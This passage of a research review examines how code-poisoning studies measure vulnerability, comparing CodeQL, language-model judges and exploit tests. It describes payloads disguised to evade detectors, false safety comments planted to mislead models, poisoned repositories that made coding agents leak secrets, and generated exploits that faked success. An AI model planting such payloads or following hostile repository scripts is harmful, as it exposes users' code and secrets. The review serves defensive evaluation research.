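| Runs but fails a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Does not run properly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| "Consensus" of all four judges | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

Tessa and colleagues emphasize the fall from the first row to the last. For SafeCoder, their text gives this fall as 54.6% to 10.2%, but their table lists 54.6% as Bandit's figure and 64.8% as CodeQL's.

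The consensus row also conflicts with the study's own rule. A program counts only if every analyzer and the tests accept it, so this share should not exceed the share that passes the tests, but it does in all three columns. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it almost equals the share that GPT-4o alone rated secure (7.0% and 10.1%). The test results are the better basis for comparison, and they show a steeper fall, from 66.3% to 5.8% for SVEN, from 64.8% to 3.0% for SafeCoder and from 98.5% to 13.3% for PromSec.

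Broken code accounts for roughly half or more of that fall with each method. The exact share can't be calculated because the table does not show which programs CodeQL flagged, but the table does limit the range. For PromSec, programs that do not run properly account for between 58.5 and 60.0 of the 85.2 percentage points, or about 70%. This range is narrow because CodeQL flagged so few of PromSec's programs. The share is between 54% and 76% for SVEN and between 46% and 60% for SafeCoder.

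The rest are programs that ran but failed a test. Some failed because of flaws that CodeQL missed, but others probably failed because they returned a wrong answer. For PromSec, missed flaws therefore explain at most about 30% of the fall. The result still counts against CodeQL as a measure of whether a model produces usable, secure code. It is weaker evidence that CodeQL overlooks flaws in working programs. The hand-checked sample by Dai and colleagues is more direct evidence of that.

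One of PromSec's programs had to read data from a web request, but it called `request.get()`, a method that the task's request object didn't have. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all labeled the program secure. A syntax check would not have filtered it out, because it is valid Python and fails only when run.

Studies handle broken code differently. Sun and colleagues remove completions that do not compile before calculating their rate. Cicalese and colleagues exclude programs that CodeQL could not analyze, which were about 13% of the Java programs and none of the Python ones. Suppose 20 of 100 completions are vulnerable, 40 are safe and 40 do not compile. The vulnerability rate is 20% if the researchers count the broken completions as safe and 33% if they drop them.

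Sun and colleagues also remove exact duplicates. This would be risky in a poisoning study, because a successful attack may lead the model to write the same payload many times, and fifty copies would count as one.

### The case for CodeQL

The best argument for CodeQL is that it can label far more completions than people could read, and that another team running the same queries on the same code should get the same labels. Sun and colleagues, who tried to make models safer by editing a small part of their parameters, sampled 25 completions per prompt at each of three temperatures and repeated this with ten random seeds. With 24 prompts, that makes about 18,000 completions for each version of each model. They describe the CodeQL results as a proxy for security and rely more on differences between methods than on absolute rates.

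Of the 41 queries they used, 29 are official and 12, written for the particular test scenarios, came from earlier research. The earlier researchers had inspected the queries by hand and reported one false positive and one false negative to the CodeQL team, which fixed both.

Sun and colleagues then checked 40 outputs themselves, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They agreed with it on 37. CodeQL raised one false alarm and missed two flaws, which gives a precision of 95.0% and a sensitivity of 90.5%. In the false alarm, a program wrote a short number into a space of 100 characters, so the overflow that CodeQL reported could not happen. In one of the missed flaws, a program requested memory and used it without checking whether the request had succeeded.

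The 90.5% is probably too high for the study as a whole, because CodeQL had flagged half of the sample but only about 30% of completions across the unmodified models. At the sample's error rates, 100 completions would include 28.5 vulnerable ones that CodeQL flagged and 7 that it missed, for a sensitivity of 80%. This estimate is also uncertain, because the miss rate is based on two missed flaws among 20 unflagged programs. A 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%, which would put the sensitivity between 56% and 97%.

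All of these values are far above the 10% in the sample by Dai and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the studies tested CodeQL under different conditions. Sun and colleagues used prompts from a benchmark built around specific weaknesses, with matching queries, and discarded code that did not compile. Dai and colleagues used a much broader set of tasks and counted flaws for which CodeQL may have had no rule. A poisoning study that plants one well-known flaw in complete Flask files is closer to the setup used by Sun and colleagues, provided the researchers confirm that their queries detect the payload.

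Comparing methods is safer than trusting a single vulnerability rate, but it works only if the analyzer makes the same errors for each method. Dai and colleagues found cases where it did not. For two models, Bearer rated the code less secure after PromSec than before, while Bandit rated it more secure. A clean model and a poisoned one may also write the same flaw in different forms. If the analyzer recognizes only one form, the comparison will be wrong. An attacker who knows the analyzer can choose the form it misses.

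## Can a language model serve as the judge?

A static analyzer needs a rule for each kind of flaw, but researchers can ask a language model in plain English whether any piece of code is vulnerable, as Hossen et al. and Tessa et al. did. The label depends on which model they ask, how they word the question and how they interpret the reply.

### Two ways to ask

Researchers can ask a language model to list any flaws in the code (an open prompt) or ask it whether the code contains one particular flaw, such as cross-site scripting (a named prompt). Yan and colleagues compared the two in 2026, when they needed a judge for CodeScan, a tool that checks whether a model has been poisoned. Their open prompt let the model list up to three flaws. They call the named prompt "one-shot", although that term usually means giving the model one worked example.

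With an open prompt, the model has to detect the flaw and judge it worth reporting. One flaw in the tests was binding to all network interfaces, which lets a program accept connections from any network its computer is on. Many programs do this on purpose. GPT-5.4 reported it in 3 of 10 samples when the prompt was open and in all 10 when the prompt named the flaw.

Naming a flaw may also lead the model to report it where it is absent, though the evidence is indirect and mixed. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. In a small pilot, they asked a model to reconsider its verdicts in light of specific concerns. It changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes produced false alarms on repaired functions. In the main study of 916 pairs, they added invented warnings that a repaired function still lacked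 a safety check. These warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it.

### Turning the reply into a label

A prompt that names a vulnerability can be answered yes or no, but an open prompt produces free text, which someone has to check for the right flaw. For CodeBreaker (2024), Yan and colleagues searched GPT-4's replies for a keyword, such as "forgery" for cross-site request forgery, and then reviewed the replies by hand. A reply that mentioned only some other problem did not count as a detection. Because GPT-4's answers vary, the researchers tested each payload ten times and counted it as evading GPT-4 if it went undetected more than six times, so a payload could qualify even if GPT-4 named the flaw in three of the ten runs.

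The Flask example shows how much depends on this step. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the plain payload, it reported server-side template injection, a flaw in which a visitor's text becomes part of the template and can run commands on the server. The flaw is actually cross-site scripting, because the template only prints the visitor's text as a value. The 2024 study apparently accepted GPT-4's answer, since it describes the plain payload as fully detected. In 2026, GPT-5 mini made the same mistake on a disguised version of the payload, and Yan and colleagues counted that version as undetected.

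A second language model can do the matching in place of a keyword search. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model compared reported findings with evidence about known vulnerabilities. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and both errors were correct matches that it rejected. This task is easier than judging code unaided because the model already has a description of the flaw.

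### How many disguised flaws do models find?

To choose a judge for CodeScan, Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 code samples covering the 15 flaws from CodeBreaker. For each flaw, GPT-4 wrote ten samples disguised to evade static analyzers and ten disguised more heavily to evade GPT-4 itself. The table shows the share of samples in which each model found the flaw.

| Judge | Disguised against static analyzers, open prompt | Same samples, named prompt | Disguised against GPT-4, open prompt | Same samples, named prompt |
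|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-4 scored low on the second half partly because the researchers made those samples by rewriting code until GPT-4 missed the flaw. The first half is a fairer test of GPT-4, and the newer models did far better than it there too.

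The averages hide large differences between flaws. These are the counts for four of them in the first half, out of ten samples each, with the open prompt first and the named prompt second:

| Flaw | GPT-4 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Jinja call | 1, then 2 | 4, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
| Binding to all network interfaces | 0, then 10 | 9, then 10 | 3, then 10 |
| Path traversal | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 |
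| Visitor's input returned in a page without escaping | 3, then 1 | 10, then 10 | 10, then 10 |

A poisoning study usually plants one flaw, so a judge's sensitivity to that flaw matters more than its average sensitivity. GPT-5 mini with an open prompt averages about 95% sensitivity, but it would have missed six of the ten Jinja samples.

Every sample was meant to be vulnerable, so the benchmark measures only sensitivity. A judge that answered "vulnerable" every time would score 100%. The researchers don't describe testing the 300 samples with exploits or reviewing them manually. GPT-4 may have broken some of the code while disguising it, as models often do when they rewrite programs. If this removed a vulnerability, a judge would lose a point for correctly calling the sample safe and gain one for calling it vulnerable.

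For the Jinja call, GPT-5 mini with the open prompt found the flaw in four of the ten samples disguised against static analyzers, but in all ten with the heavier disguise. The heavier disguise may itself look suspicious, because ordinary programs have little reason to spell out a library's name in encoded text. A model that reacts to the disguise will do well on this benchmark, but it may also flag harmless code that uses the same techniques.

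### False alarms

In 2024, Yan and colleagues collected 40 harmless code snippets and checked each by hand. Twenty used `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, and 20 decoded base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. GPT-4 reported a vulnerability in all 20 `eval()` snippets and in 13 of the base64 snippets.

These rates do not apply to ordinary completions, because the researchers chose snippets that contain the two operations. But the same operations appear in disguised payloads, so researchers studying disguised attacks need to know how their judge reacts to them. The rates also depend on the scoring rule. If GPT-4 flagged only `eval()`, its answer counted as a false alarm on a harmless snippet and as a miss on a vulnerable one.

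The 2026 benchmark has no harmless samples, so it provides no comparable figures for GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.4. The CodeScan experiments give a rough idea for GPT-5 mini. With that model as its judge, CodeScan wrongly reported 2 of 27 clean models as poisoned. This is a rate per model, not per completion, and a single scan can involve hundreds of judgments. In one error that Yan and colleagues describe, the judge read a garbled constant as a valid one and called the code vulnerable. Static analyzers tend to pass broken code as safe, but a language model may infer what the code was supposed to do and judge that instead.

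The clean models also often wrote code that binds to an empty address, which has the same effect as binding to all interfaces. The researchers acknowledge that this fits their definition of the flaw. They told the judge to ignore it anyway, because it was not the attacker's payload and would have made clean models look poisoned. This is reasonable for finding poisoned models, but the judge no longer measures how often a model writes the flaw.

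*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that the traditional analyzers and specialized language-model tools it tested on whole projects either missed nearly everything or raised overwhelming numbers of false alarms. Language models may do better at judging a short completion for one known flaw, which is a much narrower task, but the completion may leave out code that the judge needs. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that earlier evaluations underestimated language models by leaving out such context.

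### A judge with written rules

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) used a language model as the judge for all of its attack success rates. The attack targets coding tools that search a collection of code for examples and add them to the prompt, and it does not alter the training data. The researchers planted 85 vulnerable examples, each written for a particular programming task, in a collection of about 12,000. An attack succeeded if the tool retrieved the planted example and the model's answer contained the weakness the attacker had chosen.

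The judge was GLM-5.1. Its prompt is close to a CodeQL flow query written in English. It names the weakness and describes the dangerous operation, and GLM-5.1 must trace the untrusted data from its source, through each step, to the sink. If any part of that path is missing, the verdict must be "safe". The prompt states that the named weakness "is not the answer", which addresses the risk that naming a flaw suggests its presence. Code in the wrong language and empty functions count as safe, but a token defense, such as a checking function that always returns "true", does not make code safe.

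This design is more careful than simply asking whether the code is vulnerable, and a person can check each verdict against the lines it cites. But some rules are narrower than the weaknesses they are meant to detect. For example, CWE-20 covers improper input validation of any kind, but its rule covers only untrusted text used as a format string, which controls how a C program prints its output. Code that lacks some other input check could therefore be judged safe.

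GLM-5.1 judged 79 of the 85 answers from Code Llama, one of the three models tested, to be successful attacks. When the researchers replaced the planted examples with their safe originals, GLM-5.1 still found the target weakness in 25 answers.

Gadey and colleagues do not report comparing these verdicts with human labels or exploit tests. They did have a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, use the same rules to judge answers from another of the three models, Qwen 3.5. It judged two sets of answers, one from the ordinary tool and one from a tool with CodeGuarder, a defense that adds security advice to the prompt.

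| Judge | Success rate without the defense | Success rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 80% (68 of 85) | 40% (34 of 85) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 100% (85 of 85) | 61.2% (52 of 85) |

The judges disagreed on at least 17 answers without the defense and at least 18 with it. Gadey and colleagues prefer GLM-5.1 because it is larger and more conservative, and they point out that both judges show the same trend. GLM-5.1 may well be the better judge, but a lower rate is not necessarily more accurate, and two judges can share errors. Someone would have to check the disputed answers to see which judge was right, and a sample of the agreed answers to look for shared errors. Large differences between judges are not unusual. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language-model judges in software engineering, describes their decisions as sensitive to the choice of model, task format and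 prompt wording.

### Comments that vouch for the code

The planted examples in CodePoisonRAG also contain false safety comments. One function that puts a visitor's text straight into a page has the comment "All output is properly escaped to prevent injection vulnerabilities" above it. The attackers add these comments so that the code-writing model will treat the example as safe. If the model copies the comment into its answer, the comment will also be in the code given to the judge.

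Liu and Gao's results suggest that this could matter. They gave language models notes that looked like an analysis tool's output, some of which falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these false assurances lowered one model's detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points, and that of four of seven other models by 13 to 19 points. The models questioned false alarms far more often than false assurances.

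A comment inside the code may influence a language model less than a tool's report does. Liu and Gao cite two studies of comments, with differing results. In one, comments with made-up safety claims helped vulnerable code get past language-model detectors. The other tested 100 samples and found no significant effect on leading models.

Gadey and colleagues repeated their attack on Code Llama without the comments, and the number of successes fell only from 79 to 77. The comments may have little effect, or they may help the attack while also causing the judge to miss some successes. We can't tell which from this test because GLM-5.1 scored both versions. The judge called only six of the 85 answers with comments unsuccessful, so it missed at most six flaws there. For Qwen with the defense, it called 51 unsuccessful, so it could have missed many more.

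Researchers can avoid the problem by deleting comments before showing the code to the judge, since comments do not change what a program does. Telling the judge to be skeptical is less dependable. Liu and Gao tried several such instructions, and the most promising one failed when they repeated the test on new data. Having the judge check each claim against the code in a separate step worked better. When the comments gave false assurances, this step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

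### When the judge improves

A completion that counted as undetected in 2024 may count as detected in 2026, even though its code has not changed. With the text trigger and one round of training, the CodeBreaker payload designed to evade GPT-4 produced 185 insecure completions out of 400, and Yan and colleagues counted all 185 as undetected. In the 2026 benchmark, GPT-4 found none of the ten Jinja samples with this kind of disguise, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 found all ten. If the 185 completions resemble those samples, the newer models would detect nearly all of them, but the number of insecure completions would stay the same.

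A better judge can raise or lower the attack's reported success rate, depending on the judge's role in the study. Suppose 100 completions all contain a flaw disguised against GPT-4. At the benchmark's rates for the open prompt, GPT-4 would find 12 of them and GPT-5 mini about 95. If the judge decides whether the model wrote vulnerable code, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-5 mini raises the measured success rate from 12% to about 95%. If the judge acts as the victim's security check and the study counts the flaws it misses, the same switch lowers the rate from 88% to about 5%.

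Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.4 found fewer flaws than GPT-5 mini with the open prompt, and Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise the Jinja payload in a new way that several current models failed to detect. One of them, GPT-5.6-sol, identified what the disguised code did but answered that it contained no vulnerability. The prompt had asked for "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the model did not classify this one as confirmed. That answer is partly defensible, because the prompt did not include the HTML template, which might have escaped the name manually.

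As Liu and Gao point out, companies can also change a model behind the same interface, and a model may answer the same question differently even at temperature zero. A researcher who wants to rescore an old attack therefore needs the completions themselves. The published success rate does not show which completions a newer judge would label differently.

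## Can running the code settle whether it is vulnerable?

An exploit test involves running the code, whereas static analyzers and language models predict what it would do from its text. The researcher builds a working program around the completion, sends it hostile input and checks for a particular effect, such as a private file appearing in the program's response.

### An exploit test for the greeting function

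To run the completion, the tester has to add the imports, create the Flask app, join the prompt to the completion and write a `hello.html` containing `<p>Hello {{ name }}</p>`. The template has to be in two places, because the safe ending calls `render_template()`, which looks in a folder called `templates`, while the poisoned one calls `open("hello.html")`, which looks in the folder the program is run from. With only one copy, one of the endings would crash.

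The test then visits the page twice:

```python
client = app.test_client()

def visit(name):
    reply = client.get("/hello", query_string={"name": name})
    return reply.get_data(as_text=True)

probe = "<script>probe()</script>"
works = "Hello Ann" in visit("Ann")
exploited = probe in visit(probe)
```

One visit submits the name Ann to check that the function works. The other submits a script tag as the name. If the page contains the tag unchanged, the exploit worked. If the program escaped the tag, the page contains `&lt;script&gt;` instead.

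| How the function ends | Greets Ann? | What happens to the script tag | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Jinja call | Yes | Comes back unchanged | Vulnerable |
| HTML built by joining strings | Yes | Comes back unchanged | Vulnerable |
| Direct Jinja call with `autoescape=True` | Yes | Comes back escaped | Not exploited |
| `render_template()` | Yes | Comes back escaped | Not exploited |
| Direct Jinja call with the constant `"guest"` | No | Does not appear | Does not do the task |
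| Direct Jinja call; the line that opens the file is missing | No | The server returns an error | Does not run |

These labels depend only on the pages the code returns. The direct Jinja call and the joined strings get the same label, and the version with `autoescape=True` passes, however similar it looks to the payload. Disguising the payload doesn't help the attacker avoid detection, because the attack works only if the tag reaches the page.

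### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

A successful exploit proves that the program has the flaw under the conditions of the test. In this example, the tester chose the template, and the direct Jinja call would have passed with `{{ name|e }}` in `hello.html`. Checking only whether the tag comes back unchanged can also be too simple, because the browser does not run the tag if the program sends its reply as plain text. A more careful test would open the page in a real browser and check whether `probe()` runs.

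A failed exploit proves only that this input did not work. Suppose the model had written:

```python
    name = request.args.get("name").replace("<script>", "")
    return "<p>Hello " + name + "</p>"
```

The opening tag disappears, so the test reports no exploit. But an attacker could submit `<img src=x onerror=probe()>` instead, which runs the same code without a script tag.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studies whether coding agents copy flaws from existing code. These agents are language models that explore a repository, edit its files and run programs on their own. The researchers write that security tests can't cover every malicious input, but a test that triggers guarantees that the program is vulnerable. The share of programs that pass the tests is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure.

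In one experiment, agents filled a gap in a real C or C++ project where the original code had a known memory flaw. The researchers rebuilt the project and ran it on an input known to crash the flawed version. If the rebuilt project also crashed, they counted the agent's code as vulnerable. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 91% of attempts built and did not crash when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, compared with 42% when that code was insecure.

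The crashes are strong evidence, but the successes are weaker because the researchers had only one crashing input per task, made for the original code. An agent's version might have the same flaw in a place that this input doesn't reach. To reduce this risk, the researchers put the vulnerable spot at the start of the gap where they could. Apart from not crashing, the project only had to build, so code that skipped the dangerous operation entirely would have counted as a success. The difference between 91% and 42% is more reliable than either figure, because the task and the crashing input were the same in both conditions.

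One flaw can also hide another. In one of the study's web applications, a missing permission check (CWE-863) already exposed the stored data, so the test for poorly protected credentials (CWE-522) did not trigger, even though the code had both flaws.

### Watching for a stolen secret

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used execution to decide whether a poisoning attack succeeded, though it studied poisoned repositories rather than poisoned training data. The researchers hid malicious scripts in copies of 20 real projects and had coding agents work on the copies. Before each run, they placed a secret at a fixed location inside an isolated container, where a mock web server recorded the agent's outgoing requests. The attack succeeded if the body of any request contained the secret.

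The main experiment had 1,920 runs, all with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.4. The success rate depended heavily on the task:

| What the user asked for | Secret stolen |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Zhu and colleagues chose data theft as the attacker's goal partly because it is easy to measure. No legitimate outgoing request would contain the secret, so the test can detect the theft without analyzing the script. The script also carries out the whole attack during the run, whereas a poisoned completion usually leaves a latent weakness. The greeting function, for example, could serve thousands of ordinary visitors without anything going wrong. To reveal the flaw, the tester has to attack the page using input that suits it and know what effect to look for.

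The server's record also shows thefts that a judge could miss by reading the agent's messages and treating every warning as a failed attack. When the researchers gave the agent security rules, it warned the user more often, but the rules did not clearly reduce thefts. The warning often came after the script had already run.

The comparison with the secret is a plain text match, so it could miss a script that encodes the secret before sending it. This matters less here, where the researchers wrote the scripts, than it would for scripts from an unknown attacker.

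### Benchmarks with functional and security tests

An empty program passes a security test, as it does a static analyzer, so each security test needs a functional test too. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) pairs the two for 119 short programming tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWE types. The task descriptions don't mention security. Each task also has two kinds of reference solution. The insecure kind should pass the functional tests but fail a security test, while the secure kind should pass every test. Running both confirms that the tests can detect the flaw and that a secure solution exists.

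SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method for safer code, looked less effective when function and security were tested together. In SafeCoder's own evaluation, which tested them on separate tasks, the method made code much safer with no loss of function. On CWEval, fine-tuning a CodeLlama model with SafeCoder cut the share of working programs from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

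*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests complete web servers. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications, such as a calculator and a message board, with 14 web frameworks. Security experts wrote the exploits, most of which interact with the server only through its web interface, so the same exploit can test a server written in Python or Rust. Other checks inspect what the server leaves behind, for example by searching its database for badly stored passwords. In early 2025, exploits succeeded against about half of the correct programs from each model.

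The effect to look for depends on the weakness:

| Weakness | What the tester does | What counts as a success for the exploit | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | Requests a file outside the allowed folder | The server returns a marker file that the tester planted | Sun and colleagues |
| SQL injection | Puts database commands in a form field | Data changes in a way the request should not allow | Peng and colleagues |
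| Out-of-bounds memory access | Compiles the program with a tool that monitors memory | The tool reports an invalid access | Peng and colleagues |
| Denial of service | Sends input that is slow to process | The program exceeds a time limit | Peng and colleagues |
| Badly stored passwords | Tries a dictionary of common passwords on the stored data | A password matches | Vero and colleagues |
| Password hashing without a salt | Hashes the same password twice | The two hashes are identical | Rahman and colleagues |

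Newer models do better on these benchmarks but still write insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) ran CWEval on 380,800 programs from 32 models. Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results for cross-site scripting varied much more. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs had the flaw, but every version of Alibaba's Qwen models had it at the maximum rate. Gemini 3.7 Flash produced almost no cross-site scripting in Python or Go, but all its working C programs had the flaw. In C, the model has to write its own escaping function, while Python and Go need only a single call. So an unpoisoned model can fail nearly every test for the flaw an attacker wants to plant, which would leave poisoning little room to raise the rate.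 However, the benchmark has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so de Moura and colleagues treat results for single weaknesses as observations about those tasks.

### Testing the tests

Security tests are programs too, and they have bugs. De Moura and colleagues had to fix three of CWEval's tests before using them. BaxBench's experts improved their exploits by trying them on solutions written by people and by GPT-4o, but a later comparison suggests that the exploits still missed some flaws.

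That comparison comes from *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which automates the writing of such tests. GPT-5 proposes a web application, writes functional tests and looks for weaknesses in sample solutions. For each weakness, it writes an exploit and runs it on a solution. It then edits the solution to fix the flaw, or to introduce it if the solution was secure. For this edit, GPT-5 is given a description of the weakness but not of how the exploit works. The system discards any edit that breaks the functional tests, and accepts the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

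On BaxBench's own tasks, the generated tests matched or outdid the experts' tests and lowered the upper bound on security. If the new exploits are sound, some programs that BaxBench had passed were vulnerable. GPT-5 both writes the exploits and checks whether their results are correct, so von Arx and colleagues also reviewed the exploits by hand.

Sun and colleagues adapted 24 of the resulting applications for their agent study and found more problems with the exploits. Each exploit stopped at the first type of flaw it found, which is enough to show that a program is insecure but not to count its flaws. Different tasks also used different criteria for the same weakness. The researchers split the exploits by weakness, pooled the attack inputs and applied the strictest criterion to every task. Whenever a revised test triggered, they checked the logs and the code by hand. If a test never triggered,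 they inserted the flaw themselves to check that the test could detect it.

A test can also be too strict. Rahman and colleagues used 899 tasks with security tests, most of them from other benchmarks, and found that some tests enforce limits that are not in the task description. A program that fails such a test violates a requirement that a developer who had read only the description would have no reason to expect.

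### Automated exploit generation

These benchmarks use exploits written for known tasks. A poisoning study that takes its prompts from real repositories has no such exploits, so it would need a way to generate them. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnSage, which generates exploits for Java and JavaScript libraries. A static analyzer first reports possible paths from an input to a dangerous operation. A language model then works out what the input must look like to reach that operation and writes an exploit. The system runs the exploit and uses any errors to improve it, making up to 20 attempts.

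A language model told to produce a successful exploit may fake one. For command injection, success means that a particular command runs, so the exploit could run the command itself without using the library's flaw. VulnSage therefore rejects exploits that call the system's command functions directly. For code injection, it also checks that the chain of function calls at the moment of the attack includes the vulnerable library.

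VulnSage produced exploits for 254 of 475 JavaScript packages with known vulnerabilities. Anyone who took a failed attempt as evidence of safety would have wrongly judged the other 221 packages safe. For 172 of those, VulnSage's static analyzer had not found the flaw.

The researchers also ran VulnSage on about 140,000 public packages and examined 40 alerts for which it had failed to produce an exploit. In 21 cases, the analyzer had raised a false alarm. In nine, the test environment lacked system software that the exploit needed. In the other ten, the exploit required complicated input, such as text that encodes a valid image. So in 19 of the 40 cases, the failure to produce an exploit did not show whether the library was safe.

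An effect observed by running code is not always a vulnerability. In the same run, the system demonstrated 672 of the reported paths by executing them, but only 183 counted as exploits because Chen and colleagues require the behavior to be unintended. A library for running shell commands, for example, is supposed to run the command it receives.

Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, had less control over fake exploits. Their system, PoVSmith, asks the Codex agent to show that a Java application is exposed to a known flaw in one of its libraries. Of 152 generated tests, 141 compiled and 84 demonstrated the flaw. One of the others only compared the library's version number with the first safe version and raised an error saying that it had detected a vulnerable version, without carrying out an attack.

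Language models were poor at detecting such failures. Codex judged its own tests correctly 62% of the time. GPT-5.1, which saw each test and its log, was right 68% of the time and always reported high confidence. It accepted 103 tests as genuine, but 34 of them were not. Two of the researchers had to inspect every test, sometimes stepping through the program in a debugger.

A planted secret avoids much of this problem. Von Arx and colleagues put random text on the server for their exploits to find. A path traversal exploit has to return that text, which is hard to do without reading the file that contains it.

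### Unfinished code and missing packages

A length limit, such as the 128 tokens in the CodeBreaker experiments, makes completions harder to run because it can cut them off partway. If the model has finished the function and started another, the tester can delete the extra lines. But if the limit cuts off the payload, the completion can't be run, and finishing the call by hand would mean testing the researcher's code rather than the model's. Payload matching can still record the part that was generated. Researchers who choose their own limit can raise it, as De Moura and colleagues did with CWEval. They went from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 for most models because reasoning models use many tokens before they begin to answer.

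Real repository files also depend on packages, settings and other files. Peng and colleagues avoided most of these dependencies by designing tasks that use as few outside libraries as possible. This makes the tests easier to run but less useful for a payload that relies on Jinja's default settings.

As with static analysis, the result depends on how a study counts programs it could not test. Rahman and colleagues exclude them. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), which reuses BaxBench, lists them separately as "not assessed" and calculates the insecure share only from programs for which all the security tests finished. It also gives the secure share among working programs, but the number of working programs ranged from 18 to 27 out of 28, so these shares describe different sets of tasks. In a poisoning study, excluding broken programs could hide a real effect if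 long payloads are more likely to hit the token limit.

### Flaws with no immediate effect

Some weaknesses do no visible harm when the program runs. With unsalted password hashes, for example, the harm comes only if someone steals the database and guesses the passwords offline. Testers can sometimes make such a flaw observable, as with the check that hashes the same password twice. But that check would also accept SHA-256 with a random salt, which is a poor choice for passwords because attackers can compute it quickly. Vero and colleagues' dictionary attack more closely reproduces the real harm, though it succeeds only if the password is in the dictionary and the test tries the right hash function.

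Several common payloads in poisoning studies need tests of this kind. For ECB mode, the tester can encrypt two identical blocks and check whether the encrypted blocks also match. For disabled certificate checks, the tester can run a server with an invalid certificate and see whether the program connects. A low iteration count in password hashing is harder to detect by running the code, because the main sign is that the hashing finishes sooner. Reading the number in the code is simpler and more reliable.

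### The cost per completion

Writing the tests takes far more work than running them. Von Arx and colleagues estimate that a BaxBench application took about three hours of expert work. Their automated system needs under two hours of computing, less than $4 in model fees and about 15 minutes of human checking. Running an agent can also be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues ran each combination of settings, project and attack only once.

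For ordinary completions, one test can check every sample from the same prompt. Aghakhani and colleagues' 40 test files yielded 6,000 completions per model. At three hours per file, writing the tests would take 120 hours, or 72 seconds per completion. At 15 minutes per file, it would take ten hours, or six seconds per completion. These estimates are rough, because rebuilding the project around someone else's file may take longer than writing tests for a new application. Still, exploit tests seem practical for the main results of a poisoning study, at least when the payload is a flaw like cross-site scripting, whose effect can be observed as soon as someone attacks it.

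## What happens when the attack is shaped by the detector that scores it?

A detector's score is easiest to interpret when the detector wasn't used to build the attack, but some studies use the same detector to design the attack and to score it. Some of them train the model on code that the detector flags, so a high score may partly show that the model learned what the detector recognizes. Others rewrite the payload until the detector stops flagging it, and that detector then can't be used to tell whether the attack worked.

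### Training on what CodeQL flags

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL at almost every stage of *Poison with Style*. They took example functions from CodeQL's own collection and had a language model write about 120,000 short programs around them. The programs that CodeQL flagged became the vulnerable training examples, and those it passed became the secure ones. After adapting a vulnerable function to a new prompt, the researchers used CodeQL to confirm that the flaw was still there. They also measured attack success rates with CodeQL alone. They argue that using the same tool throughout "avoids tool-induced bias".

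This keeps the definition of "vulnerable" consistent, but it also carries CodeQL's errors from the training data into the score. The invented oracle from the first section checked 100 pieces of code. It flagged 36, of which 30 were vulnerable, and passed 64, of which 10 were vulnerable. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write code like the 36 when the trigger is present and like the 64 when it is absent, and the model learns this perfectly.

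| | Vulnerable according to the same oracle | Truly vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 100% | 83% (30 of 36) |
| Without the trigger | 0% | 16% (10 of 64) |

The detector scores the attack as completely successful because the model has learned to produce code that the detector wrongly flags, along with code that is actually vulnerable. Testing on new prompts would not reveal this, since the detector would make the same mistakes on the new completions.

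The size of the effect depends on how accurate CodeQL is on the code being scored. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with human labels and found a precision of 67% and a sensitivity of 34%, which implies that about a third of the programs CodeQL passed were vulnerable. Precision can be much higher when the queries are written for a known weakness. Sun and colleagues found a precision of 95% with such queries in their study of model editing. Tran and colleagues also used queries of this kind to score their completions, so false alarms may be rare in their results.

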